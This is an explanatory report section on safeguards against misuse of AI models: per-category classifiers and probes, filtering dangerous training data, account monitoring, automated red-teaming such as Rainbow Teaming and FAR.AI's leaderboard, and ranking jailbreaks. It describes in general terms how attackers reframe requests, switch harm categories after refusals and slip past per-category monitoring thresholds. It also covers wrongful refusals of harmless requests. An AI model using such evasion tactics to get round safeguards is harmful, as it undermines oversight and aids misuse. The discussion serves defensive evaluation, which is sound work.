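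Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 strict with biologists' requests. Its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, was much larger than for any earlier model. Other safeguards covered work on developing advanced language models, and at first users couldn't tell when these were active. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made the safeguards visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them. Anthropic explains that, as with the biology questions, an Opus model may answer most blocked requests instead. This limits the harm to users and, because the Opus model is less capable, what an attacker gains.

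#### What it would take to cover more subjects

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to covering every harm category, because a developer could run a probe for each one with very little extra computation. On Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model, a probe would use about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would use about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

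Writing rules, producing examples and testing for every harm category would take a lot of work. If each of MLCommons' eleven categories needed as much testing as Anthropic's final design received, testers would need about 19,000 hours in total. The classifiers would also refuse more harmless requests. Eleven filters that each refused a different 0.05% of traffic would together refuse 0.55%, or about one request in 180.

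Even that is probably optimistic, because far more harmless requests resemble fraud or an invasion of privacy than weapons work. A developer could use weaker filters in those categories, perhaps ones that add a warning or pass the request to a less capable model instead of refusing. This is a sensible compromise for milder harms, but it would leave some of the gap open.

### Removing dangerous training data

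A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, explains that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

Ensuring that a model lacks dangerous knowledge would be a strong defence against reframing, because recasting a request cannot elicit knowledge the model does not have. This defence also suits open-weight models, whose users can remove refusal training and run the model without filters.

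*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind the post, tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers filtered out text that could help with biological threats, then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

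The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents can ask the model to explain them. This may matter more as more models work as agents that look things up themselves. A developer would therefore still need to filter what the model reads and writes.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into data filtering, but the details and effectiveness of current methods aren't publicly known.

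Data filtering probably won't work equally well for every harm. Making a biological weapon requires specialised facts, and a developer can remove many of the texts that contain them from the training data. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Fraud and harassment require even less specialised knowledge, since a model that can write a persuasive letter can write a scam. Filtering is therefore most promising for the harms that already have the strongest safeguards, and unlikely to help with the categories attackers would switch to.

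### Monitoring accounts over time

A filter that judges each message separately gives an attacker a fresh chance with every attempt, but account monitoring can combine evidence across attempts. Suppose a filter flags 30% of an attacker's attempts and the developer reviews any account with three flags. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 96% chance of triggering a review, even though the filter misses most of them. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests, a user who sends 1,000 requests has only about a 1.4% chance of triggering one.

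These invented numbers leave out the users who need the most care. A filter might flag 1% of a virologist's 1,000 legitimate requests, or about ten, which would almost certainly trigger a review. The developer therefore needs reviewers who can tell a virologist from an attacker. Users also lose some privacy when their conversations are reviewed.

Monitoring is one of the few defences that could catch target substitution directly, but only if the developer counts flags across categories, including the milder ones. Someone who is refused once each about explosives, poisons and hacking would have three flags in total but only one in each category. The account thresholds in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra cover only biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity, so if a user switched from hacking to fraud, the fraud requests might not count towards them.

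It is hard to say how well monitoring works in practice. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they happen, among Fable 5's safeguards but gives no figures for it there. Anthropic also analysed 832 banned accounts, but we can't tell from them how many attackers it missed. The closest thing to a test is GAO's covert investigation, in which platforms suspended accounts but the investigators still got their plans.

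A developer could measure this fairly easily by having testers open new accounts and attack the model for a week, then counting how many accounts the monitoring team closed before the attack worked. If some testers changed harm category after each refusal, the developer could also learn whether the team notices substitution. Stolen accounts would remain a problem because the suspicious history belongs to somebody else.

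### Searching for gaps

All these defences work better when a developer knows where its model is weak, but there are too many combinations of harm category and attack style for people to check by hand. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method developed partly at Meta, automated the search. The program keeps a grid like the returns-desk table, with harm categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell stores the request that has drawn the worst answer so far. The program uses a language model to rewrite a stored request to suit another cell, then tries the new version on the model under test. If a judge model rates the answer as worse than the one drawn by that cell's current request, the new version replaces it. After many rounds, the developer has a map of the weak cells and a set of requests to use in safety training.

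A newer example, FAR.AI's leaderboard test, searches a far larger space of attacks. Timm and colleagues estimate that their 67 techniques can make more than 100 million attacks. Testing just the 1,500 they tried on all 360 requests and four models would have taken about 2.2 million runs. The first screening round used only 40 requests and took 240,000 runs. This screening misses few effective jailbreaks. If attempts are independent, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the eight requests in a domain, while one that works 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance. Developers could use the same approach to check many more harm categories with a reasonable number of runs.

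The quality of an automated search depends on its judge and its list of categories. If the judge is too strict in one category, the map shows a weakness that isn't there. The search also doesn't test for harms missing from the list.

The search should also count wrongful refusals, or the developer may fix a weak cell by making the model refuse everything in it. *FORTRESS* (2025) is a good example to follow because it pairs each of its 500 expert-written attacks with a harmless version. The attacks fall into ten subcategories covering weapons, political violence and crime, but with about 50 attacks in each, *FORTRESS* can detect only large gaps. If a model's true failure rate in a subcategory is 10%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

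Developers then have to publish their findings in a form others can compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or how they compare across models. Its seven recommendations concern biology, but a developer could help with every kind of harm by publishing a failure rate and a wrongful-refusal rate for each category, because an average alone can hide the worst result.

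#### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for the whole industry, based on its test. Under this Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily found combination of common jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The leaderboard test, which has a 75% threshold, scores each domain separately, so strong protection in one can't make up for weak protection in another. Grok 4.5 fell short despite good results in biology.

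Timm and colleagues recommend five measures for reaching the standard:

- monitoring the model's private reasoning as well as its answers
- monitoring its internal activity with probes
- filtering requests and answers independently, with the earlier conversation taken into account
- training the model so that users can't override the developer's safety instructions
- testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones

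*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that all the weaknesses FAR.AI found belong to known types of attack and that defences against them already exist. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, which supports this claim. But their developers worked on layered defences for more than a year to reach that level, and a smaller company might need longer.

The standard is useful mainly for identifying models with poor safeguards, which common techniques can easily break. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to other techniques. The test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, though these attacks are often the most effective against strong safeguards. It also doesn't count a jailbreak that works on 70% of cyber requests as universal, even though most attackers would find one very useful.

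The bigger limitation for uneven safeguards is the choice of domains, because a model could pass in all five and still help with fraud, stalking or self-harm. FAR.AI reasons that a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons and hacking, where developers have worked hardest, is probably weak elsewhere too. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that a model with strong safeguards in those domains is strong elsewhere. A developer that spent its whole budget on passing might even make the other gaps worse. Adding a few common harms to the test, perhaps with a lower passing standard, would reduce that risk.

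#### Deciding which gaps to fix first

A thorough search will probably find more gaps than a developer can fix at once. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for ranking cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a real attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools scores zero overall. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

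This is a sensible way to rank gaps, because a high success rate matters little if the answer is worthless to the attacker. It would need changes for other harms. Advice that encourages self-harm, for example, can do terrible damage without giving anyone a new ability, so a scale that starts with ability would score it too low.

Outsiders find gaps too, but they often have trouble reporting them. AI Frontiers describes inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing, and usage policies that may prohibit the testing itself. Anthropic now has a public programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it covers only cybersecurity. A researcher who finds that a model readily helps with fraud may have no comparable place to report it, so developers may hear least about failures in the categories with the weakest safeguards.
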